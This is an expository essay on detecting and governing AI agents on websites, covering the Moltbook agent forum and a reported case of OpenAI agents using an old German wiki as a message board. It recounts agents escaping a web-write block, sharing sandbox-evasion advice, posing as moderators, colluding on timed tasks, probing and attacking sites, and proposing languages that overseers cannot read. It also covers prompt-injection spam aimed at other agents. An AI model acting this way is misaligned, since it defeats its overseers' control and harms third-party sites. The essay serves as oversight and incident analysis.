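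European law may restore some of researchers' access to X's data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failing to give researchers data (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this failure. MLex reports in *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) that X has six months to carry out the plan, and that the EU's Board for Digital Services found it inadequate overall.

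### Accounts that act in step

Well before the data closed, many researchers had turned from judging single accounts to looking for groups. Each account in a coordinated campaign can look normal on its own. Comparing accounts also needs no labelled examples, so it can reveal kinds of bots that no training set contains.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that links accounts into a network based on traces they share, such as images, hashtag sequences, retweets or timing. The method detected coordinated groups in case studies that included US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation.

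Links are a simple example of such a trace. The analyst lists the links that each account has posted and calculates a similarity for every pair of accounts. One common measure divides the number of links that both accounts posted by the number that either posted:

similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A and B each posted 20 links and 15 were the same, they shared 15 of 25 different links, so their similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. If they had only one link in common, it would be 1/39, or about 0.03. The analyst then connects every pair of accounts above some threshold, say 0.5, and treats each cluster of connected accounts as a suspected group. To compare timing, the analyst can do the same calculation with the minutes in which each account posted. Posting the same link in the same minute is stronger evidence than either match alone, and sharing an obscure link is stronger evidence than sharing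 the day's main headline.

Base rates matter here too, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million passes the threshold by chance, the network will contain about 50 false links between accounts.

A real group may also be innocent. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), which builds similar networks, notes that sincere activists can help a state's campaign without knowing it. An analyst needs evidence beyond the network to tell these activists from the campaign's organisers.

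### When every account is software

Checking whether an account is a bot is pointless on a forum where every account is an agent, because the base rate is 100 per cent and no classifier score can change that probability. A CAPTCHA would shut out the intended users, so a forum such as Moltbook needs a test that admits machines and excludes people. Version 4 of Botometer relied on human accounts being more alike than bots are, but an agent-only forum has no human accounts to compare with. A classifier could still learn to recognise spam or fraud by agents, given enough labelled examples.

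Hosts would still find it useful to know which operator runs an account, but an agent's writing is poor evidence of this. Posts that read alike may come from the same model, but thousands of unrelated operators may use that model, and one operator can use several. Identifiers attached to agents would directly show who operates them, but only for operators who cooperate. Otherwise the host has to rely on its own records, such as sign-up details, payments and network addresses.

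The host also needs to know how many accounts share an operator, since one person with 500 agents could make an opinion look popular or outvote everyone else. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues describe an earlier Facebook system that assumed fake accounts would connect mostly to each other. That assumption is weaker among agents, because an operator's 500 accounts can easily acquire links to the rest of the forum if honest agents reply to any post they read.

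Coordination detection carries over better because it never depended on whether the accounts were human. But it assumes that unconnected accounts rarely make the same unusual choices, and agents built on the same model often do. Suppose two operators who have never met both tell their agents to post a news summary at eight every morning. If both agents use the same model, they may choose the same story, link to the same article and phrase the summary almost identically, so they would appear on a coordination network to be working together.

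A match between two agents may prove little about whether they are colluding. In the Anthropic run in which 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name, two agents picked at random would both have used that name about 35 per cent of the time. If unconnected agents match that often, a match would be less than three times as likely from a colluding pair as from an unconnected one, even if colluding agents always matched. If unconnected people chose the same name only once in a thousand times, and colluding people always did, a match would be 1,000 times as likely from a colluding pair.

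A host could correct for this by giving unconnected copies of a model the same public posts, counting how often their choices agree, and flagging only pairs of agents that agree much more often than those copies do. To do this well, the host would need to know which model each agent runs on and roughly what its instructions are, and usually only the operator and the developer know both. A host that suspended agents simply for acting alike would mostly punish customers of the most popular model.

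## Moltbook, a forum built for AI agents

Moltbook is an internet forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, though people may read it. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Schlicht designed it for agents, so he could have planned from the start how to identify them and keep reliable records.

Schlicht built Moltbook very quickly. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes how he explained his idea to his own AI agent, which he had named Clawd Clawderberg after Meta's chief executive. Schlicht said he didn't write any of the code himself. He also put Clawderberg in charge of moderating the forum. Five days after he began, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts.

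### How agents use the forum

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, the same program as TomWikiAssist, which also posted there. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, and the owner adds Moltbook to it as a "skill", a text file of instructions for a task. The agent registers with the forum and receives an API key, a long password that it sends with every request. The owner then claims the agent by email and with a post on X.

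The forum resembles Reddit. It has topic groups called submolts, threaded comments, upvotes and downvotes, and a running score for each agent called karma.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026) that the skill file instructs each agent to check in regularly by fetching a second file from Moltbook's server and following it step by step. The interval was about four hours until Moltbook shortened it to 30 minutes on 5 February. At each check-in, the agent looks at recent posts, may comment or post, and then stops until the next one. Moltbook can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing one text file, a kind of control that Wikipedia and X don't have over the bots on their sites.

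### Who is behind an account

*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. But Gal Nagli, who led the research, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). If the total included those accounts, the other owners had an average of about 29 agents each.

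By 6 June 2026, Moltbook claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which it listed 206,839, or 7 per cent, as "human-verified". Far fewer accounts were active in the early weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected posts from 120,811 accounts over 40 days, up to 9 March.

The researchers also looked at the X accounts that owners had used to claim their agents. Of 106,916 accounts, 99.99 per cent were linked to exactly one agent. The researchers concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, but that doesn't rule them out, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71 per cent of the accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography, and the median account had no followers. Many may belong to people who opened an X account just to claim an agent, but accounts opened in bulk would look the same.

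Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found strong signs of a bot farm. Four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This timing showed the kind of coordination that social media researchers look for. Comparing what the accounts wrote wouldn't have exposed them, because their comments were more varied than an average account's.

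Moltbook also had the opposite problem, with people posing as agents. At launch it had no way to check that a post came from an agent, and Reece Rogers, a Wired journalist, posted there without using one. In February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit machines and keep people out. Whoever submits a post has a short time to solve a lobster-themed maths problem written in garbled text before the post can appear. A language model can read the text immediately, but a person would struggle to read it in time.

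Critics pointed out that a person can use a script that sends the puzzle to a language model and then posts whatever the person wrote. A solved puzzle therefore shows only that a model was available when the post was sent, not who chose the words. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, reports that people got past the site's verification to run spam campaigns and plant instructions aimed at other agents.

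The owner's post on X may be more useful to an overseer, because it gives the host someone to contact. But the owner of an empty X account, unlike the operator of a Wikipedia bot, has no reputation to lose if Moltbook bans the agent.

### The exposed database

On 31 January, Wiz told Moltbook that outsiders could read its database. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault, which 404 Media reported that day. The database held the API key of every registered agent, so anyone who copied a key could post as that agent. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some, agents had shared working credentials for other services, including OpenAI accounts.

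Wiz counted 35,000 exposed email addresses. A Reuters report, *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole*, puts the number of owners' addresses at more than 6,000, so most of the 35,000 seem to have come from people who had signed up for a planned product for software developers.

A host that stores private messages has to protect them. Moltbook stored agents' private messages without encryption, and outsiders could read them as easily as its own staff could. Owners may not have known to change passwords that their agents had shared.

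The fault also made the forum's logs less reliable, because outsiders could alter posts as well as read them. Wiz demonstrated this by editing a live post. Moltbook blocked such changes about three hours after Wiz first made contact and fixed the last known gap 16 minutes later. But nobody can be sure that a post from the first few days reads as its author wrote it, or that the agent named on it sent it. Many of the posts that made Moltbook famous date from those days. If someone happened to save a copy of a post before it was altered, that copy could reveal the change.

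The forum went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February with every API key reset. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The reset locked out anyone who had copied a key, but every owner also had to reconnect their agent.

The share of promotional posts rose from 20 per cent before the shutdown to 28 per cent after the restart. Li suggests that owners with something to sell reconnected fastest. This is plausible, though promotion was already increasing before the shutdown. If Li is right, closing the whole forum drove away casual users and left it with a larger share of advertisers.

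### Moderation by an agent and by votes

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They don't report which posts Clawderberg removed or why, so its work is hard to judge directly. Their data does include spam flags on 131,657 posts, or 10 per cent of the total.

These flags missed at least three-quarters of the most common kind of spam, if automated messages for minting cryptocurrency tokens count as spam. The largest submolt, called "general", held 831,889 posts, and 64 per cent of them, about 533,000, were minting messages. The whole forum had only enough spam flags to cover at most a quarter of these. The messages followed a fixed format, so they should have been among the easiest for a program to recognise.

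Votes from other agents didn't make up for this. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 per cent of votes on Reddit. On Moltbook, posts received 3.16 million upvotes and only 19,340 downvotes, and the 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes.

The researchers also used a classifier to label posts and comments as safe or harmful. The ten accounts with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The classifier rated only 0.22 per cent of political content as safe, which suggests a high false positive rate, so its totals may overstate the amount of harmful content. But the shortage of downvotes across the forum doesn't depend on the classifier.

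A likely reason is that the check-in file didn't include voting as a step. A reference document encouraged voting, but agents mostly ignored that document. They did comment, and more than half of first comments arrived within a minute. But in 86 per cent of threads nobody replied to a comment, and 91 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. Volunteers on Wikipedia notice bad edits because they read pages and return to them, whereas agents on Moltbook rarely returned to anything.

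### What happened when Moltbook changed its instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes. For most of these changes, they compared the week before with the week after.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day for each agent | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
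| 8 February | Caps on posts and comments in an agent's first 24 hours | Actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Verification puzzle added to the instructions, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
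| About 1 March | New check-in steps, including a rule not to post just because time had passed | Posts fell by 48% |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. Their own figures give only partial support for this.

The cryptocurrency ban probably caused much less than the full 83 per cent fall in cryptocurrency posts, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Their share of posts in "general" only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, so all other posts there, which the ban didn't cover, must have fallen by about 79 per cent. Posting had surged just before the ban and was dropping anyway.

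The effect of the caps on new agents is also hard to judge. New agents were limited to three posts in their first 24 hours but averaged 3.57 on their first day, so the limit evidently didn't hold for all of them. Their comments dropped sharply, but comments were collapsing across the whole forum at the time, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day to fewer than 10,000 a day by 11 February.

Spam rose after the puzzle entered the instructions, but this does not necessarily mean the puzzle failed, because Moltbook loosened its rules on following at the same time and some posts from the previous week already carried verification results. The puzzle may also have hidden much of the new spam. Two-thirds of posts after 25 February were still waiting for verification, and according to the instructions, a post would become public only after passing. Verified posts rose by only about 19 per cent, from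 roughly 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while total posts rose by 160 per cent.

The March change suggests that guidance can work if it is in the file that agents follow at every check-in. The rule against posting out of habit was only a sentence in that file, with no technical limit to enforce it. But the new file also told agents to reply first to comments on their own posts, and the share of threads in which the author took part didn't rise. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so replies may have increased later.

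A host can easily influence many agents at once by editing the instruction file. But this has no effect on operators whose scripts ignore the file, and spammers have the most reason to ignore it.

### A controlled test on a simulated network

Several of Moltbook's changes overlapped, and agents were joining and leaving throughout, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. In a simulation, researchers can run the same network with and without a change. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network of 500 users, all simulated by a language model. Each user had a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. Each user's feed held five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

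The network soon developed problems familiar from human social media. To measure political division, the researchers used the E–I index:

E–I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

It averaged −0.84 over five runs, meaning 92 per cent of ties were within a party. About a tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. More partisan users were also slightly more popular.

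Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes that other researchers had proposed for real platforms. In the original network, the most-followed user had 203 followers on average.

| Change to the network | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers in time order | 56 | Partisan users gained more influence |
| Show fewer heavily reposted posts | 132 | No measurable effect on political division |
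| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Little effect on anything |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Slightly less division, but attention was more concentrated overall |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little effect on anything |

Showing posts in chronological order was the only change that greatly reduced the concentration of attention, but it also made partisan users more influential. Favouring empathetic posts brought the E–I index to −0.74, which means 87 per cent of ties were still within a party. The researchers made each change stronger than a commercial platform would, so they regard these effects as upper limits.

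Another simulation had better results. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways of showing 13,835 agents more verified news. All three increased engagement with news, and moving news to the top of the feed worked best. But this study measured whether agents responded to what they saw, whereas Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed whom and who gained influence. Making agents react to a post is easier than changing the network that grows from many such reactions.

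Both simulations used agents that imitated human users, and neither included spammers or owners with products to sell, so their detailed results may not hold on Moltbook. They still suggest that a host should test a change for side effects before relying on it, and a simulation is an inexpensive way to do that.

### How much did agents do on their own?

In its first week, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and called for the end of humanity. Some readers thought these posts showed what AI agents do when left alone. Others thought people had written the posts or told agents to write them.

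Li tried to settle this from the timing of posts. An agent that acts only at its check-ins should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at odd times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li counted accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

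The main weakness of this method is that agents can post irregularly without human involvement. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook agents, notes that an agent may respond to a mention, lose its connection when its owner closes a laptop, or decide at a check-in not to post. Skipped check-ins alone could explain many of Li's results. If an agent posts with probability p at each check-in, its CoV is √(1 − p), so it would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its check-ins. An agent that posted at one in ten would have a CoV of 0.95, close to Li's threshold for human influence.

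Another problem is that the check-in interval changed on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data. Suppose an agent posted at every check-in, with ten gaps of four hours before the change and fifty gaps of half an hour after. Its CoV would be 1.2, so Li's method would wrongly count it as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting accounts acted irregularly. One of them performed 58,995 actions with a typical gap of about a hundredth of a second, which no person could do by hand.

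Li tested the method against the shutdown. In the first six hours after the forum returned, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li took as evidence that people were reconnecting their agents. But elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that regular accounts became more common in the days after the restart, and attributes this to their returning first. The two explanations contradict each other. Since every owner had to reconnect, it is also unclear why autonomous agents would have returned at a different time.

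Li also traced six popular themes to the accounts that first posted about them, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Only four of those accounts had enough posts to classify. If 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous account about half the time, so this finding is weak evidence that people started the themes.

Evidence of human involvement is stronger in particular cases. Platformer reports that many of the most widely shared Moltbook posts were fake, and that several about agents wanting to talk privately seemed to advertise commercial products. *When Agents Talk* also notes that owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. But when the blogger Scott Alexander connected his agent, it wrote posts much like the others. Many of the agents used Anthropic's Claude, which is known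 to drift towards discussing consciousness when copies of it talk to each other. Moltbook's instructions also suggested starting discussions about life as an AI.

Language models probably wrote most of the text on Moltbook, with the agents' owners and the site's instructions strongly influencing what it was about. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many posts people directly requested, and statistics for the whole forum don't help much. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that activity and popularity on Moltbook were spread as unevenly as they tend to be on human forums, but automated posting could produce such patterns whether or not people prompted it.

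A host can remove a harmful post without knowing who thought of it, but the post's origin matters more when deciding what to do next. If an owner asked for the post, the host should deal with the owner. If many agents running on the same model produce similar posts unprompted, only the model's developer can fix the cause.

Posts about new languages show why overseers should consider both possibilities. In *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed languages for agents. Some proposals aimed to make messages shorter and reduce the computation needed to process them, and others aimed to keep human overseers from understanding them. The proposals don't show that any agents used the languages, and some may have come from people seeking attention. But a monitor that reads only ordinary text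 would miss messages in such a language, whether an agent or a person invented it.

### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed price. DW reported that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta seems to have been more interested in identifying agents than in the forum. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive, Vishal Shah, praising Moltbook for creating a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Existing customers could keep using the forum temporarily, but it was still running ten months after its launch.

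Within days of the purchase, Moltbook changed its terms of service. According to Digital Today, the new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do and require users to be at least 13. Moltbook's June figures suggest that only 7 per cent of its registered agents have a verified human behind them, so the terms may be impossible to enforce against whoever runs the rest.

In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta wanted to build a network of billions of its Muse agents that would work together for people and businesses (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*). It is unclear how this network would operate. If Meta runs it, the company would both develop the agents and host the space where they meet. It could then compare what agents post with their transcripts, which Moltbook could not do because its agents ran on their owners' computers.

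## DseWiki, a public wiki taken over by agents

In May 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI developed and operated the agents, so it held their transcripts, but the wiki's host had no connection with the company. The wiki was 25 years old and almost abandoned, with 20 edits in the previous decade, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from that report, which researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on 4 September.

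### From lists of links to a message board

The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one task, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question. During a break of about 43 minutes, it could search the web and run experiments but didn't know what would be asked next. It then had 65 seconds to answer the next question. Under limits like these, an agent that could read another agent's answer had a large advantage. OpenAI had blocked the agents from writing to the web, but they found a way to do it.

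On 11 May, agents tried to edit a public test wiki. They first managed to post on DseWiki on 24 May, and initially left only lists of links useful for their tasks. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, a human moderator first cleaned up the wiki on 2 June.

Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They now wrote to one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. On 20 June, one agent posted advice on getting round a restriction in OpenAI's sandbox, and 14 minutes later another reported that the advice had worked. Some agents posed as the site's moderators. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July on a different topic.

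The pages the agents left on the wiki point to ordinary searches for public statistics. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes their assignment as probably a test of hacking ability, but the pages don't support this. This suggests that agents can start looking for ways around their restrictions even when their task doesn't involve hacking.

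### What the different totals count

Press reports give totals ranging from more than 15,000 edits to about 18,000 posts. The higher figure is collusion.wiki's count of everything it attributed to the agents across several sites. The lower figure appears in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) and covers only edits on DseWiki. Ars Technica places all 18,000 on DseWiki, but collusion.wiki says only that most of the activity happened there.

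The true totals are probably higher, because DseWiki reliably keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, another of the wikis keeps only those longer than 100, and a few deleted pages cannot be recovered.

None of these figures is a count of agents. Ars Technica reports that the posts carried about 3,700 different names, but the agents chose the names themselves, so an agent could have used several names or shared one with other agents.

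### One moderator and 400 new pages a day

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, described the clean-up in a post that the startup network eChai republished. For five days, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The backlog at the end was therefore:

(400 − 100) × 5 = 1,500 pages

The moderator then spent every evening for five weeks removing the rest, about 43 pages an evening. This was possible only because the agents had almost entirely stopped adding pages. If they had continued at the same rate, the backlog after five weeks would have been 12,000 pages, even if the moderator had managed to delete 100 a day.

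Four moderators working at that pace could have deleted as many pages as the agents posted, but the wiki would still have been useful to the agents. If the moderators had met every evening and deleted everything posted since the evening before, a page would have stayed up for 12 hours on average, and about 200 pages would have been readable at any moment. An agent with 65 seconds to answer a question needs a page to last only until it has read it. To keep agents from using the pages, the moderators would have had to delete each one within minutes, at an average of one page every 3.6 minutes, day and night.

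Deleting pages also did nothing to the agents that wrote them. The agents noticed the deletions and adapted to them.

Blocking works better when there are few accounts to block. On Wikipedia, an administrator stopped TomWikiAssist with one block because it used only one account. The agents on DseWiki posted only about five times under each name. Even if the moderator had blocked every name immediately after its first post, 3,700 posts would still have appeared, and any blocked agent could easily have chosen a new name. Blocking network addresses would also have been unreliable, because the agents' traffic didn't all come from the same place.

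Wikipedia's speed limit of 20 edits a minute for a single bot would not have helped either, because the agents' 13,000 edits in a week averaged only about 1.3 a minute. DseWiki needed a limit based on its own normal traffic, which was about two edits a year. If a program had closed the wiki after ten edits in a day and kept it closed until someone checked it, it would have stopped nearly all of the agents' edits without inconveniencing anyone.

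The agents' posts on DseWiki were easy to detect, but the moderator had no intervention that reached the agents. Humans edited the wiki so rarely that a monitor flagging every edit would have raised about one false alarm every six months. The moderator began removing the agents' posts within nine days of the first one, using no special tools.

Closing the wiki to new edits would have protected it, but the agents had other sites to use. Only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it probably did, since OpenAI-related network addresses first visited the wiki on 21 June, a day before the edits ended. The agents' return in July suggests that whatever OpenAI did was incomplete or applied to only one set of tasks.

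### Who could see what

| Party | What it could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The wiki's host | Edits and the network addresses of visitors | Delete pages and restrict editing |
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts, including their chain of thought | Stop the agents or change their tasks |
| The public | Page histories and a log of visitors' addresses | Search the records and publish what they found |

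The public could see more here than on Wikipedia, because DseWiki publishes a log of its visitors' addresses. The log let outsiders tell that someone at OpenAI had probably been looking at the wiki. It also exposes ordinary readers, and collusion.wiki warns its own readers about this before they visit. A host that wants to help investigators could keep such a log privately for a few months instead of publishing it.

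The wiki kept earlier versions of the pages the moderator deleted, and Von Arx and colleagues used these to reconstruct what the agents had written. Without them, the deletions could have destroyed the evidence. For a host in this position, hiding a page from agents while keeping a copy for investigators is better than erasing it.

OpenAI had by far the fullest view, but it needed a reason to look. The public doesn't know what led OpenAI's staff to the wiki on 21 June. Stan writes that no automated monitoring caught the activity. That is true of how the public learned of it, but an internal alert could have led the staff there.

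### How outsiders found the posts

Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Byrd, a quantitative trader turned researcher, found the posts in late August, three months after the first one. According to Stan, nobody had tipped them off. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July after coordinating on a message board on OpenAI's own servers, and the two researchers wanted to know whether agents had left traces elsewhere. Willison says the team asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, and the team followed them up.

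Anyone could have read these pages since May, but few people had reason to look at a dormant wiki. The search succeeded because the researchers first guessed where agents would go, and they might have missed agents that went somewhere less predictable.

The researchers had two main reasons to attribute the posts to OpenAI. The first was that the agents said they came from OpenAI, which is weak evidence because models can be wrong about their own origin. For example, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud that sometimes called themselves Claude, probably by mistake.

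The visits from OpenAI-related addresses are better evidence, because nothing the agents wrote could have produced them. OpenAI's staff might have visited after hearing about another company's agents, but then the edits stopping a day later would be a strange coincidence. Ars Technica notes that the attribution was partly an educated guess until OpenAI confirmed it.

The researchers had no access to the agents' chain of thought, so they didn't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing, and they could only infer the agents' motives from what they posted. The posts also can't show what share of the agents that could have taken part did so, because an agent that found the wiki and decided not to use it would have left no trace.

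It is also unclear how so many agents arrived at the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught them to go there. If agents that used the wiki scored better on their tasks, training would have reinforced whatever they had done, and later agents might have started out knowing where to look. If so, clearing the wiki would not have been enough, because the knowledge would have been in the model. OpenAI could check this by looking for transcripts in which the wiki's address appears before the agent's searches had returned it.

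### What OpenAI knew and when it said so

On 26 June, five days after the first visit, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki. That day accounts for 30 per cent of the activity that collusion.wiki attributes to people at OpenAI. Someone at the company therefore probably knew of the wiki about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 9 to 13 July.

A Reuters report of 4 September, which Willison quotes, gives a later date for when OpenAI learned of the incident. Its anonymous sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. The two accounts could both be right if staff saw the wiki in June and senior officials heard about it later.

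Reuters also reported that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. As Willison points out, the denial is narrow. It doesn't address resistance from anyone outside the legal team.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its final report on the Hugging Face attack, and so did METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Neither report explicitly mentioned the wiki. METR (2026) concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July and left earlier incidents during training out of its scope. OpenAI's omission is harder to judge. Collusion.wiki suggests that a different group of agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's report didn't strictly have to cover DseWiki. But mentioning it would have shown readers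 that agents at OpenAI had already set up a message board on the open web during a much more ordinary task.

In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds a third omission. On 31 August, OpenAI answered a letter from Congress without mentioning the wiki, although Mowshowitz thinks one of the questions clearly asked about such incidents. He calls this a cover-up. Willison finds a deliberate cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites where anyone might find it. It is well established that OpenAI knew and didn't tell the public, but its reasons are much less certain because the main evidence about them comes from anonymous sources.

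After the researchers published their findings, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Rhein-Zeitung's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* (2026), published on 5 September, named the agents as the source of the posts. OpenAI disputed that the activity was hacking and said it had not reviewed the report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

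OpenAI said it still had to work out how to report behaviour of this kind. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 9 September that it was preparing a framework for disclosing "misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. The framework would cover training, evaluation and deployment. This implies that OpenAI had no such standard in June, when its staff apparently first saw the wiki.

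Critics didn't accept that this excused the silence. Mowshowitz wants disclosure to be mandatory, so that companies can't choose which incidents to reveal. Stan objects that OpenAI published general risks, including that its new Astra model sometimes tries to evade oversight, but withheld an actual case. The owner of a small wiki needs specific details to check, such as the address of an affected site and the dates of the edits, which a general warning doesn't provide.

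Von Arx went further and said she doubted that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. This is possible but hard to establish. OpenAI was best placed to prevent the attack and apparently already had the information, so disclosure would have had to create enough outside pressure to change how the company ran its agents within about two weeks. The case for telling other hosts is simpler, because they could have searched their own records before those records expired.

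### The search for other sites

Once the DseWiki posts were public, other investigators could search for the same text elsewhere, and Satter and Seetharaman report that many found identical strings on other sites. Unconnected agents running on the same model might well produce the same short phrase, but they would be very unlikely to produce the same long, arbitrary sequence of characters, so a long, arbitrary match is stronger evidence that the agents are connected.

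Within a week, collusion.wiki had added ten sites. Fortune (2026) reported 12 or more further sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14. These lists overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and much of the activity had no independent confirmation. Volunteers could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't trace most of the new sites to any company.

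One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008. Fortune reports that agents made nearly 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics for Iowa. Agents' activity also exposed one user's access key, which appeared with their queries on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University.

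Reuters reported that investigators had also found traces of agents on the personal websites of two Polish technology workers, on wikis about games and on a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Reuters contacted the owners of these sites and the chemistry teacher, but none of them replied. Any plan that relies on hosts to watch for agents will leave some sites unwatched, because many old websites accept contributions long after their owners have stopped paying attention.

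By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. In a statement that Satter and Seetharaman quote, it said that a wider review had so far found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face attack. This did not rule out smaller incidents, including ones like DseWiki.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, later examined the public records of a service that scans web pages for security threats. They found that agents had used the service to get around their restrictions from at least 6 March, more than two months before the first edits to a wiki. They linked some of this activity to the groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. The agents had also made three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website.

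The same service later led volunteers to the agents on Tencent's cloud. Between 28 September and 8 October, these agents used the service to try to answer questions about places in China. Eicher and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had worked together. Heavy traffic from many agents to one site may therefore resemble message-board traffic even when the agents are not using the site to communicate.

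Hosts made some discoveries themselves. Januschewsky points out that the Wikimedia Foundation, not OpenAI, reported the activity on Wikimedia's servers in October.

Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours tracing the agents using only public data. They found that agents had gained access to some staging environments, which are test versions of websites, and had probed the sites of organisations such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But some records no longer existed or were inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. Settling this would require the affected organisations' server logs or the agents' transcripts.

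## The hidden message board inside OpenAI

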